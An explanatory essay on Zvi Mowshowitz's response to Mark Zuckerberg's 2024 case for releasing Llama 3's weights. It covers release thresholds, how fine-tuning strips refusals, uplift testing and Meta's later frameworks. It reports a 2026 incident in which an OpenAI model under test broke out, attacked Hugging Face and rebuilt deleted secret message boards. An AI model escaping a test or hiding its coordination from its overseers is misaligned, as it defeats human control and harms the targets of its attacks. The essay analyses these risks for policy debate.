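# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Mark Zuckerberg on releasing Llama 3's weights (April 2024)

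## What did Zuckerberg say, and why was Meta giving Llama 3 away?

Llama 3 is a family of large language models (AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece) from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 April 2024, Meta let almost anyone download the first two models for free. The same day, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with researchers, founders and historians, published *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 78-minute conversation with Meta's chief executive. Much of it was about why a company would spend billions of dollars on AI and give the result away.

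A few days later Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who writes at length about AI and takes seriously the possibility that it could wipe out humanity, replied with "On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg". The first half of the post consists of notes on the podcast. The second half assesses how good and how safe the models are, and what might happen once Meta releases a bigger one.

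### What Meta released

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from simple tasks at enormous scale, chiefly predicting the next word of a text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions, suit human preferences and get better at particular jobs such as coding. Fine-tuning is further training of this second kind. It takes far less computing power than the original training, and it can change what a model will do, including whether it refuses to help with a crime.

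A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it however they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI instead kept the weights of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, on servers it controlled. Customers sent text in and got text back, and OpenAI could filter the traffic, alter the model or cut a customer off.

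Zuckerberg calls this "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code. "Open weights" is more accurate. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open various AI models are, lists Llama 3's training data as undisclosed, and users have to request access and sign a consent form before downloading the weights.

The two April models, 8B and 70B, are named for their 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Each came in a pre-trained version and a version tuned to follow instructions. In its announcement, Meta (2024) said it had trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), seven times as many as it used for Llama 2, and called them the best models of their size. Zuckerberg told Patel that the 8B was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. A third model, with 405 billion weights, was still in training. It already scored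 around 85 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, against about 82 for the 70B, and Zuckerberg hoped to release it later in the year.

Llama 3's licence let most people use, copy and modify the models without paying, but with restrictions. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) reproduces these in a marked-up comparison of the two licences. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Nobody could use Llama 3 or its output to improve any language model outside the Llama 3 family, a ban that Meta dropped in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Similar restrictions had applied to Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) had found the 700-million threshold ironic given Meta's altruistic tone about open source.

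### The business case

Patel asked whether Zuckerberg would still release a model that cost Meta $10 billion if testers had found it totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah", Zuckerberg replied. He had said earlier that he would hold back a model that it seemed irresponsible to release. The case for release therefore depends on how giving away something so expensive could help Meta.

Zuckerberg began by distinguishing products from infrastructure. Meta doesn't publish Instagram's code, but it does publish much of the infrastructure underneath. His main example was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta gave away the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, and suppliers organised their production around them. Volumes rose, prices fell, and by Zuckerberg's account Meta saved billions of dollars on equipment.

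He expected something similar from Llama. Meta was going to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps a hundred billion or more. If outsiders worked out how to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $2 billion on a $20 billion bill, or $10 billion on a $100 billion one, which is as much as Patel's hypothetical model would cost.

Meta wanted the model for its own apps and would have paid the $10 billion training bill whether or not it released the weights. The saving from a release should therefore be compared with the money Meta could have earned, or the lead it could have kept, by holding the weights back. Zuckerberg thought Meta would give up little by releasing them as long as other companies had competitive models.

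The 10% figure is the weaker part of the argument, because Zuckerberg offered it as an illustration and didn't estimate how much outsiders would contribute. Open Compute is only a partial guide. Servers got cheaper because factories made more of them to a common design, but weights already cost almost nothing to copy, so the savings would have to come from better software for running Llama or from chips that suit it.

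His next argument was about control. Zuckerberg complained that Apple and Google decide what other companies may build on mobile phones. They take a share of the revenue, and Apple has at times refused to let Meta launch a feature, which upset him more. He feared that a handful of AI companies would likewise sell access to closed models and dictate what developers may do with them. He repeated this argument a year later in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, adding that a company that sells access to its model can change it overnight and break the apps that depend on it.

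Avoiding dependence on OpenAI and Google is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but a weaker reason to give it away, since a closed Llama would make Meta just as independent. Zuckerberg's argument for releasing it was that other developers dislike gatekeepers too, so they will adopt an open model and Meta will benefit from their improvements. He compared the model to Meta's databases and caching systems, which he said everyone can share because the apps Meta builds on top remain different enough from anyone else's.

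Meta also wanted to earn some money from Llama directly. Zuckerberg explained the licence's user threshold as a way to make the biggest companies talk to Meta before reselling its work. If Microsoft or Amazon rents out Llama through its cloud service, he thought Meta should get a share of the revenue. He said that Meta had such deals for Llama 2 with basically all the major cloud companies, though he did not know how significant the income would be and called it "not the main thing". The clause serves this purpose only roughly, because it depends on how many users a company has and not on whether it resells the model. A smaller cloud company could therefore rent out Llama and owe nothing under the clause. Mowshowitz doubted that the clause would bind Chinese companies at all.

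Zuckerberg admitted that many investors did not understand this and thought the openness was a passing phase. He compared them to Romans before Augustus, who could think of peace only as a rest between wars. Mowshowitz agreed with him, at least about the investors. He estimated that Llama 3 had moved Meta's share price only briefly, by about 1% at most, and concluded that the market was "asleep at the wheel".

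Zuckerberg himself raised one exception to the case for giving Llama 3 away. He said the calculation becomes "trickier" if the model "ends up being more of the product itself", because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think AI had reached that point yet.

### Is the model the product?

Mowshowitz emphasised this point, which he credited to Ate-a-Pi, a pseudonymous Twitter commentator. If Meta does not give away its products, and it gives away Llama, then it does not regard Llama as a product. Mowshowitz thought this also applied to the 405B model and future Llamas. He also thought it typical of people who favour open weights that "they do not actually believe in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

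This is too strong as a report of what Zuckerberg said. He told Patel that Meta had realised it had "to solve general intelligence" to make its assistants good enough, and that AI would probably surpass people at most things at some point. But the AGI he described arrives gradually, one capability after another, and remains a tool. He compared it to the arrival of computers and thought that intelligence might turn out to be quite separable from consciousness and agency. Someone who expects AI systems that can do most valuable work on their own would hardly treat the model as infrastructure, like a database, because access to it would be worth more than any app. So Mowshowitz is roughly right about the forecast behind the business case, even if "never expects the AI itself to be the product" ignores the exception Zuckerberg had just spelled out. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, the commercial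 case for releasing weights also gets weaker as the models get more capable, even apart from safety.

Ate-a-Pi explained the modest forecast more cynically, arguing that Meta can pay for AI out of its profits while its rivals have to excite investors. Mowshowitz accepted that this mattered at the margin, and added that Zuckerberg had a motive to play AI down, because he would be delighted if Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic found it harder to raise money. Still, Mowshowitz believed that both sides meant what they said.

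He also thought that Zuckerberg's account left out some of the motives. The 405B model looked too slow and expensive to run for Meta's users, who give the company attention rather than money and whose lifetime value to Facebook he put at around $300 each. He thought it would instead help train Llama 4 and attract staff to Meta and developers to its ecosystem. It would also hurt competitors such as Google, which would have to sell access to their models while customers could run Meta's for the price of the computing power. Mowshowitz called this an attempt to sabotage rivals "into a race to the bottom".

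Zuckerberg did not say this to Patel, and we can't tell from the interview what he intended. Whatever he intended, Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little when the price of a good model falls towards zero, while a company that depends on selling access to its model loses a great deal. Mowshowitz also noticed that Meta's best commercial reason to invest in AI, putting an assistant in front of everyone who uses its apps, is if anything a reason to keep the weights private.

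### Character.ai and content moderation

Ate-a-Pi also offered a business explanation for the release, and Mowshowitz disagreed with nearly all of it. Ate-a-Pi argued that Character.ai, a company whose users chat with AI characters, was the biggest threat to Meta and that the release would undercut it, presumably by giving everyone a good conversational model. Mowshowitz expected the release to help Character.ai, which could use the better model to improve its service. So could all its imitators, some of them less scrupulous. People stay on Meta's networks because their real friends are there, and Mowshowitz observed that AIs get more capable while those friends stay the same.

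Meta had its own ambitions in this market. It had introduced 28 chatbots modelled on celebrities the previous September, according to Platformer's *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks*, and Zuckerberg told Patel that he wanted to give the roughly 200 million creators on Meta's platforms AI versions of themselves to talk to their fans. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, even by Zuckerberg's own reasoning. Cheap models hurt companies that sell models but help those that build products on them. If Meta can safely share its model because its apps set it apart, then Character.ai is safe too, because it would keep its characters and habitual users after a free model appeared.

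The other disagreement was about content moderation, the work of finding and removing fraud, incitement and fake accounts. Ate-a-Pi regarded moderation as Meta's real product and thought that open models would make it easier, because people outside the company could discover the problems and deal with them there. Mowshowitz called this "insane". Meta's filters have an advantage partly because Meta has better AI than the people it is filtering, and a release hands those people the same AI. Zuckerberg had himself described the fight against election interference as an arms race that Meta wins by improving faster than its opponents. Outsiders may well find problems sooner when they can examine the model, but it is hard to see how that would make up for better-equipped opponents. (Whether shared AI favours defenders in general is a larger question, and Zuckerberg had more to say about it.)

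### Mowshowitz's verdict on the interview

Mowshowitz still thought it was a great interview. Zuckerberg mostly struck him as a real person with his own perspective, including at times on open source. But during one stretch defending open-source principles, Zuckerberg sounded to him like "someone else's speech on a tape recorder". Mowshowitz was harsher in July than in April. When Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open source alongside the 405B model, Mowshowitz wrote in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that Zuckerberg had now abandoned "any sense of balance".

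In April, Mowshowitz found Zuckerberg's comments on catastrophic risk lacking in detail. Zuckerberg granted that bioweapons were a reasonable worry, and he argued that limits on energy and other physical resources made a sudden leap to extreme intelligence unlikely. But he did not say what would count as a sign of danger or what Meta would do if it saw one, and when Patel suggested a written policy, he steered back to fraud and violence. Mowshowitz thought Patel could have pressed harder for specifics. He also thought Zuckerberg dodged the subject because Zuckerberg did not expect the dangerous capabilities to exist, a belief Mowshowitz had also found beneath the business case.

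## Would Meta stop releasing weights if a model became dangerous?

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would not release a model's weights if it saw "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and felt it would be irresponsible to share them. Patel asked several times over the next half hour what such a change would be.

### What Patel asked

Dwarkesh Patel began by asking for an example of something Meta might see while training Llama 4 or Llama 5 that would make it hesitate. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. Meta had sorted the harmful things people do on its social networks into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch them, and he thought something similar would be possible for language models. He was concerned with behaviours that Meta could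 not mitigate once they appeared.

Meta's experience with social media is a poor guide to releasing weights, because Meta runs its social networks itself. When a new kind of fraud appears on Facebook, Meta can change its filters, delete the posts and ban the accounts. It can't do any of this to a copy of Llama on someone else's computer, so any protection has to be in place before the release and keep working however people modify the model.

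Patel made much the same objection. He imagined a model that could look at a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus and explain what to change, as a helpful biologist might. If Meta mitigates this by fine-tuning the model to refuse, someone else can fine-tune the refusal away. "That's true", Zuckerberg replied. He thought most people would use the model as it came, but agreed it was an issue that some would act in bad faith and try to strip out the protections. He then argued that a single institution having much stronger AI than everyone else could be just as dangerous. That may be a reason to release a risky model anyway, but it doesn't help identify which models Meta would hold back.

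When Patel pressed him on bioweapons, Zuckerberg suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the model's training, a mitigation that doesn't rely on refusals. Patel also asked about a model that lied to its developers. Zuckerberg wondered how anyone would distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods by mistake, and said he worried more about people using AI to spread misinformation.

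Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework like those of other labs, which named concrete capabilities that would stop them from releasing a model or even deploying it themselves. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" and turned to fraud and violence. He guessed that these mundane harms would be the main problem with the current models, the next generation and maybe the one after that, and he didn't want to neglect them. Patel answered that a company as big as Meta could handle both kinds of risk.

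Zuckerberg's best reason for not naming a threshold was that a model can be good or bad in too many ways to list in advance. This is a good argument against claiming a complete list, but Patel had asked for one example. A company can name a few capabilities that would be enough to stop a release while admitting there may be others.

### Mowshowitz's case for stating a threshold

Mowshowitz suspected that he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which capabilities would make it unwise to publish a model's weights. They disagreed about whether such capabilities were coming. Mowshowitz considered this "all the more reason to spell out what that threshold would be".

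This is a good argument, because people who expect different futures can still agree on what to do in each of them. If Zuckerberg was right that AI would remain a tool for a long time, Meta could promise to withhold a model that could, say, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and go years without having to withhold one.

Mowshowitz thought that "everyone sensible is at core talking price", meaning that sensible people agree some models are safe to release and others would not be, but disagree about where to draw the line. He urged caution in drawing it because nobody can undo a release, models may soon be smarter than people, and some of the dangers may be ones nobody has thought of.

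The first of these matters most for Meta. OpenAI could find the right limit partly by trial and error, but a company that publishes the weights can't take them back if it sets the limit wrong. It will also have spent a great deal of money on the model by the time it sees a worrying test result, so it will have a strong incentive to judge the result less worrying than it would have a year earlier.

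Zuckerberg's alternative was for Meta to decide release by release, based on what its own staff and outside researchers had observed and what it could mitigate. This could work if each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, because harm from one release would serve as a warning about the next. It would work much less well if a dangerous ability appears suddenly from one model to the next, or if people take a long time to discover what a model can do.

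### Whose safety?

Mowshowitz also objected to the approach to safety in Meta's announcement and model card, the technical summary published with Llama 3. As he read them, Meta was treating safety as a property of each deployment, dependent on what the deployer wants. Meta supplies a model with some safety training and optional input and output filters, which each developer is responsible for using. Mowshowitz was willing to believe that Meta had developed Llama 3 responsibly for use in the way OpenAI used GPT-4, but he thought publishing the weights had to be judged separately. He tested Meta's approach against three kinds of user.

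An ordinary user wants the model to behave well. Meta still had to work on this, particularly because it was offering Llama 3 to everyone on its social networks, but Mowshowitz assumed that it had probably done all right.

Another user tries to bypass the safeguards on a model hosted by Meta or another company, for example by cleverly phrasing a forbidden request. Mowshowitz considered setting up a prediction market on whether anyone would do this with Llama 3, then found that someone had already bypassed its safeguards. He didn't blame Meta, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't prevent it either.

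The remaining user runs an altered copy and has no interest in any filter. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. Mowshowitz assumed that Meta had no plan for this user and was simply hoping the model's full power was not very dangerous. He added that it might indeed not be very dangerous.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had defended the opposite view a month earlier in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, a model can't be called safe or unsafe without specifying where and how someone will use it, so trying to fix safety in the model alone is unlikely to achieve much. Phishing supports their case. An email asking someone to follow a link may be ordinary business or attempted theft, depending on where the link leads, and the model writing it may not have that information. Email filters and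 banks are better placed to stop the theft.

Both sides can be right about different harms. The harm from phishing depends almost entirely on context, and other defences exist. With detailed help on a biological weapon, the harmful ability is in the model, and a person who wants to use it chooses the context. Only this second kind of harm requires a release threshold, and it may be among the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest for such harms, and it gets stronger as models can do more for people with little expertise.

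### Testing the version people will have

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the tests that Meta reported with the 405B model in July 2024 was that if people can remove a model's safeguards, testing it with them on is weak evidence about the risk of publishing it. Meta had found "insignificant uplift" for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, where uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it. In the Llama 3 paper, Meta describes a hacking exercise in which 62 of its staff worked first with only the internet and then, on a similar task, with the model as well. For chemical and biological weapons, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with Llama 3 and some without.

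Mowshowitz would give this result only partial weight, and only if the testers had a version of Llama 3 that Meta had deliberately made unsafe. Ideally, he thought, they could also fine-tune the model to make it better at the task and add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in many steps. People keep inventing better scaffolding after a release, so a published model can become more capable without its developer changing it. He had the same complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, if Meta's testers could only write prompts. In April, Patel had told Zuckerberg he hoped that evaluators of future models would be able to fine-tune them, "unlike in this case", and Zuckerberg didn't dispute it.

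Mowshowitz thought the 405B model was safe enough to release, but he based this on experience with other models of about the same ability. He worried that Meta's tests would have missed a problem if there had been one. Joshua Saxe, who works on security at Meta, responded to a similar concern by pointing out that the company had published its security tests and a paper about them. Publishing the tests lets outsiders repeat and improve them, but outsiders can run them on the actual weights only after Meta has released the model.

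A reader of the April post asked Mowshowitz about a possible compromise, requiring developers to offer a new model through an API (access to the model on the developer's own servers) for some time before publishing the weights. Mowshowitz called this "better than nothing" but said that if the safeguards stayed on, the trial would not show whether the weights were fine to publish. The trial would catch some problems from ordinary use while the developer could still withdraw the model. To learn more, the developer would have to let trusted testers remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model during the trial.

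OpenAI ran a test much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers played the part of a well-resourced attacker and trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than other developers' open models, but not a substantial advance over them. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

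This is a much better test than questioning a model that still refuses dangerous requests, but its reliability depends on how well the testers try to make the model dangerous, and OpenAI's comparison also depends on whether it rated o3 correctly. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models, so testing with the safeguards in place would understate the danger most for the models most worth worrying about.

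Researchers have also tested Zuckerberg's suggestion of leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection could withstand. The filtering did no visible damage to their other abilities.

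So Zuckerberg's suggestion was good, and better than the refusals he had been defending, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of what was missing. Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

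### What Meta did next

Meta had withheld or delayed models for safety reasons before the interview. In 2023 it kept back Voicebox, a model that generates speech, because of the potential for misuse. It also delayed a mid-sized Llama 2 model because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. Neither was Meta's leading language model, so we can't infer from these cases what it would do with much more money and prestige at stake.

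As Mowshowitz read it, Zuckerberg's July 2024 manifesto left out the promise. He found no mention of catastrophic or existential risk, even to deny it, and concluded that Zuckerberg was pledging to "plow ahead" unless someone stopped him. Mowshowitz said he would have considered the release good on balance if Zuckerberg had affirmed a reasonable policy for later models, even one with a more distant threshold. Leaving out the promise did not withdraw it, though, and Mowshowitz allowed that the pledge to plow ahead might be just talk, which Zuckerberg could drop when he had a reason to hold something back.

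In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, the sort of document Patel had asked for. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and lists scenarios that could lead to catastrophe. In one, an AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. In another, an AI enables people with little or moderate skill to make known biological or chemical weapons. The framework also includes the kind of mundane harm Zuckerberg had talked about, in a scenario where fraud causes widespread economic damage.

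Meta sets two thresholds. A model is "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. Meta will stop developing such a model. A model is "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a scenario but would not be enough on its own. Meta will not release such a model until it has reduced the risk to a moderate level.

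The framework was progress on what Zuckerberg had said ten months earlier, because Meta had now named some capabilities and said what it would do about them. But Meta has a lot of room to judge what counts as "significant" uplift. Because the definition also includes the word "uniquely", a model that only does what other available tools can already do would not count as critical, however dangerous those tools are. No threshold covers a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control, which Patel had also asked about. Meta also still relies on mitigation, and for open weights the framework will only work if Meta ignores any mitigation that a user can remove.

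Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025. In a public letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that surpasses humans and helps each person pursue their own goals, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking hadn't particularly changed. One reason he gave for keeping a model closed was that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Another was that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and he wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors.

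The second reason is commercial, and it makes Meta's later decisions hard to interpret. The easiest case is Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta announced in April 2025 while still training it. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models at the same time. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, which is a quality problem unrelated to any safety threshold.

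In April 2026, Meta announced the first of a new family of models in *Introducing Muse Spark* but did not release the weights. In July it followed with Muse Spark 1.1, which developers could use through an API. Either of Zuckerberg's reasons for withholding weights would explain this. Meta was now selling access to its models, the exception he had described to Patel in 2024, so it had a commercial reason to keep the weights whether or not the models were dangerous.

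Meta then returned to open weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published another essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he expected people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. In 2024 he could leave the threshold for later because he thought dangerous capabilities were a long way off, but he can't easily say that now that he expects superintelligence so soon.

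In early September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It had therefore given no safety or commercial reason for holding them back.

The most informative case is Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the 405B. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers "the most severe risks", and that the model met the thresholds for release. This is a considerable change from 2024, when Zuckerberg had no threshold to offer.

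It is harder to say how much protection the change provides. Meta didn't state the thresholds in the announcement, or say whether its testers had tried to fine-tune the model into something dangerous. It did say it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. But Zuckerberg had admitted to Patel that this kind of mitigation could be stripped out, and on the same page Meta explains which software to use for fine-tuning the model. Meta published detailed results in the model card but promised the full evaluation report for "soon", so outside experts will only be able to check that report for mistakes after the weights are out.

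Meta also decides for itself whether a model has met the thresholds, though that may change to some extent. According to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the August essay, Zuckerberg proposed an AI safety governance system that involves independent directors. The system's value will depend on whether those directors see the test results before a release and can stop it.

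## Does giving everyone the same AI protect people from its misuse?

When Zuckerberg admitted to Patel that people could strip the protections out of an open model, he added that keeping powerful AI closed might be just as dangerous. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An untrustworthy government or company with much stronger AI than everyone else could do enormous harm. This worried Zuckerberg more than an AI system doing something bad.
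2. Open source software gets safer over time, because many people can examine it and everyone can install the improvements.
3. If AI is just as widely available, the AI systems that different people run will keep one another in check.

Zuckerberg concluded that the best protection against misuse was probably a good open model that became the standard. Mowshowitz thought such a model would help attackers at least as much as defenders.

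### The hacker from the future

Zuckerberg asked Patel to imagine a hacker who travels back in time a year or two with everything people have since learned about security holes. The hacker could break into almost any system. A very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself, giving its owner the same advantage. Zuckerberg said society deals with such holes partly through open source software, because once someone has written a fix, banks, hospitals and governments can all install it.

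The analogy illustrates well why a lead in AI is dangerous. But the hacker's list of holes would be just as useful to defenders, who could close them before anyone attacked. So the analogy supports giving defenders a head start at least as well as it supports giving everyone the same AI at the same time. If everyone gets it at once, defenders have to fix all their systems, while an attacker only needs to find one they haven't fixed yet.

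Patel asked how open models would stop someone from causing mayhem. Zuckerberg said that a weaker AI will have less success hacking into a system that a stronger AI protects. That is plausible, but the defender must have the stronger AI, and a public release gives both sides the same one. Defenders could still have an advantage by running more copies, since a bank can afford more computing power than a thief. In July 2024, Mowshowitz asked why anyone should assume that extra computing power would be decisive, and complained that Zuckerberg didn't say.

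Zuckerberg's manifesto that month also compared AI to Linux, the free operating system, and argued that open models would be safer from accidents because many people could scrutinise them. Mowshowitz agreed that scrutiny was an advantage, but thought it had worked for Linux because what is safe for the user is also safe for others. If a flaw lets strangers into your server, you are the main victim, so you install the fix. Someone who wants an AI to help with fraud has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse. A company might also run its AI in a way that is profitable for itself but risky for everyone else, without intending any harm. Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg's division of harms into intentional and unintentional ones overlooked what happens when everyone follows their own incentives.

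Weights are also much harder to inspect than code, because a programmer can spot what is wrong with a faulty line by reading it but can't do that with billions of numbers. Researchers learn a lot from having the weights, but a developer can let them study a model's insides without publishing the weights. In *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), Mowshowitz thought this could be a better trade-off for dangerous models, as long as nobody repeated Meta's mistake with the first Llama, whose weights leaked after Meta sent download links to many people.

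Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for other software than for the AI itself. A capable model that costs little to run could help a small hospital or a volunteer project find security holes it could never have paid an expert to look for. This is a benefit of releasing weights, but it doesn't depend on attackers also having the model, and they will use it to look for the same holes.

### Meta's advantage over its attackers

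Zuckerberg has more experience moderating social networks than defending hospitals, and he described two different moderation problems to Patel. He said hate speech isn't very adversarial, because people don't get better at being racist, so Meta's AI can improve faster than they do. But he said governments that interfere in elections do get better. When Meta blocks one technique, they work out what it did and return with another, though he thought Meta was winning this arms race.

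Zuckerberg's July manifesto cited Meta's networks as evidence that deploying AI widely protects people. Mowshowitz replied, much as he had to Ate-a-Pi, that sharing the AI gives away Meta's lead. Zuckerberg had previously said that only a company with Meta's resources could do content moderation. Mowshowitz didn't entirely agree, since small communities often defend themselves well, but he thought a target as attractive as Meta needed both scale and greater expertise than its attackers.

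Meta would keep other advantages after a release. It can see how accounts behave across its networks, delete them, and use far more computing power than a gang of scammers has. A government with advanced technology may also gain little from Llama, because it can get good AI elsewhere. A release probably helps smaller operators most, especially those a company like OpenAI would cut off if it caught them.

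Mowshowitz also had a more general worry about filters. They work if judging something is easier than producing it, even when the attacker chooses where and how to attack. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without being good at finding one, however devious the proof's author is. Spam and fraud are harder to filter, because an attacker with the same AI as the filter can write a thousand versions of a message, test them in private, and send only the ones that get through. Mowshowitz thought email, search and social media might all be vulnerable to this once the AIs on both sides were about equally capable.

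Mowshowitz was generally confident that people could handle deepfakes and misinformation, and he thought it would be useful to discover any weaknesses early, while there was time to adjust. So he argues here that sharing AI makes defence harder, without claiming that defenders are bound to lose.

### Giving defenders a head start

Zuckerberg's hacker became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to Platformer's August column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the AI agents coordinated the hacking on secret message boards and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them.

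This was a closed model that OpenAI was testing internally, so keeping weights private clearly doesn't guarantee safety. The incident also does little to support Zuckerberg's argument. He was worried about bad people having the strongest AI, but in this case the AI did something its owner had not wanted. If many people had been running the same model, there would have been more opportunities for this to happen.

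OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give such abilities to defenders first. Platformer reported that OpenAI was releasing its model GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders, and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with its model Mythos. Defenders in these programmes get something like the time traveller's list before attackers do. A developer can give them this head start only while it controls the weights.

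It is harder to say whether early access has worked better than a general release would have. We can't observe what attackers would have done if they had Mythos on the first day. Counting the security holes defenders found wouldn't settle it either, because a hole stays open until someone installs the fix, and attackers might not have found it for years anyway. The argument for giving defenders access first is still better, since they need time to install fixes. But a company decides who counts as a defender, and it may leave out the small hospital.

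The head start is also temporary. In late July, Mowshowitz expected open models to reach the level of Mythos within about a year. He thought people could try to fix enough holes before then or put up with the damage, and he expected some of both. He didn't think anyone could make the open models themselves safe.

A reader with experience of hunting for security holes replied that criminals and governments would probably be using open models of that level in 2027. The reader expected this to be awful but survivable, and thought it would leave computer security much improved. Defenders would need huge amounts of cheap AI to get through it, and the reader saw no problem with publishing a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Without its safeguards, such a model could cause "serious headaches", but the reader thought it very unlikely to threaten humanity. This is only one person's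 forecast, but it is a better version of the hardening argument than Zuckerberg's, because it identifies a level of AI that would help defenders a great deal without being the most dangerous available.

Companies with a commercial stake have also joined the wider dispute. That July, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and a long list of companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected to its claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. As Mowshowitz reports them, neither the letter nor Amodei's reply includes measurements that would settle the question.

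### Bioweapons

Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons did not work like computer security. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything in the world was like that, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had other AI to balance them.

This is a bigger concession than Zuckerberg made it sound. A bank can use AI to block a hacker's AI, but AI can't directly stop a virus from infecting people. Patel suggested that the rest of the world might develop vaccines very quickly. AI could help with that, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease was spreading.

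When LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, covered Zuckerberg's manifesto in *Zuckerberg* (2024), its readers argued about this. One wrote that attack is so much easier than defence that nobody should publish a sufficiently powerful AI. Another replied that the science of nuclear and biological weapons is already widely known, and that the hard part is production. That is a good answer to worries about a model that repeats textbooks, but not to Patel's example, in which the model helps with production by looking at a failed culture and explaining what to change.

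In an August 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz distinguished hacking from biological attacks. He expected warnings from hacking to escalate gradually, starting with attacks on soft targets, whereas a biological attack either crosses the threshold for a self-sustaining pandemic or doesn't. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the following twelve months at roughly 5%. We shouldn't read much into the exact number, but the distinction is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument. Zuckerberg expects AI to become safer as the world gets hardened "progressively", which works only if people survive the early failures and learn from them.

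Platformer had a similar complaint about Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay. Zuckerberg suggested adjusting mitigations if AI enabled new biological attacks, but did not explain how he would deal with a harm that people can't learn to manage by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### Let it spread, manage it or suppress it

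In his April post, Mowshowitz compared the spread of open models to an approaching pandemic. A country can let the disease spread, try to manage it, or suppress it early. He thought people found both letting Covid-19 spread and suppressing it unacceptable, so they tried to manage it, which "did not go great".

Mowshowitz wasn't optimistic that letting AI spread, by publishing everything and relying on competition, would turn out well. He preferred to suppress the danger early by preventing the release of sufficiently capable models. He thought this would be quite practical if Zuckerberg was right that energy would limit AI.

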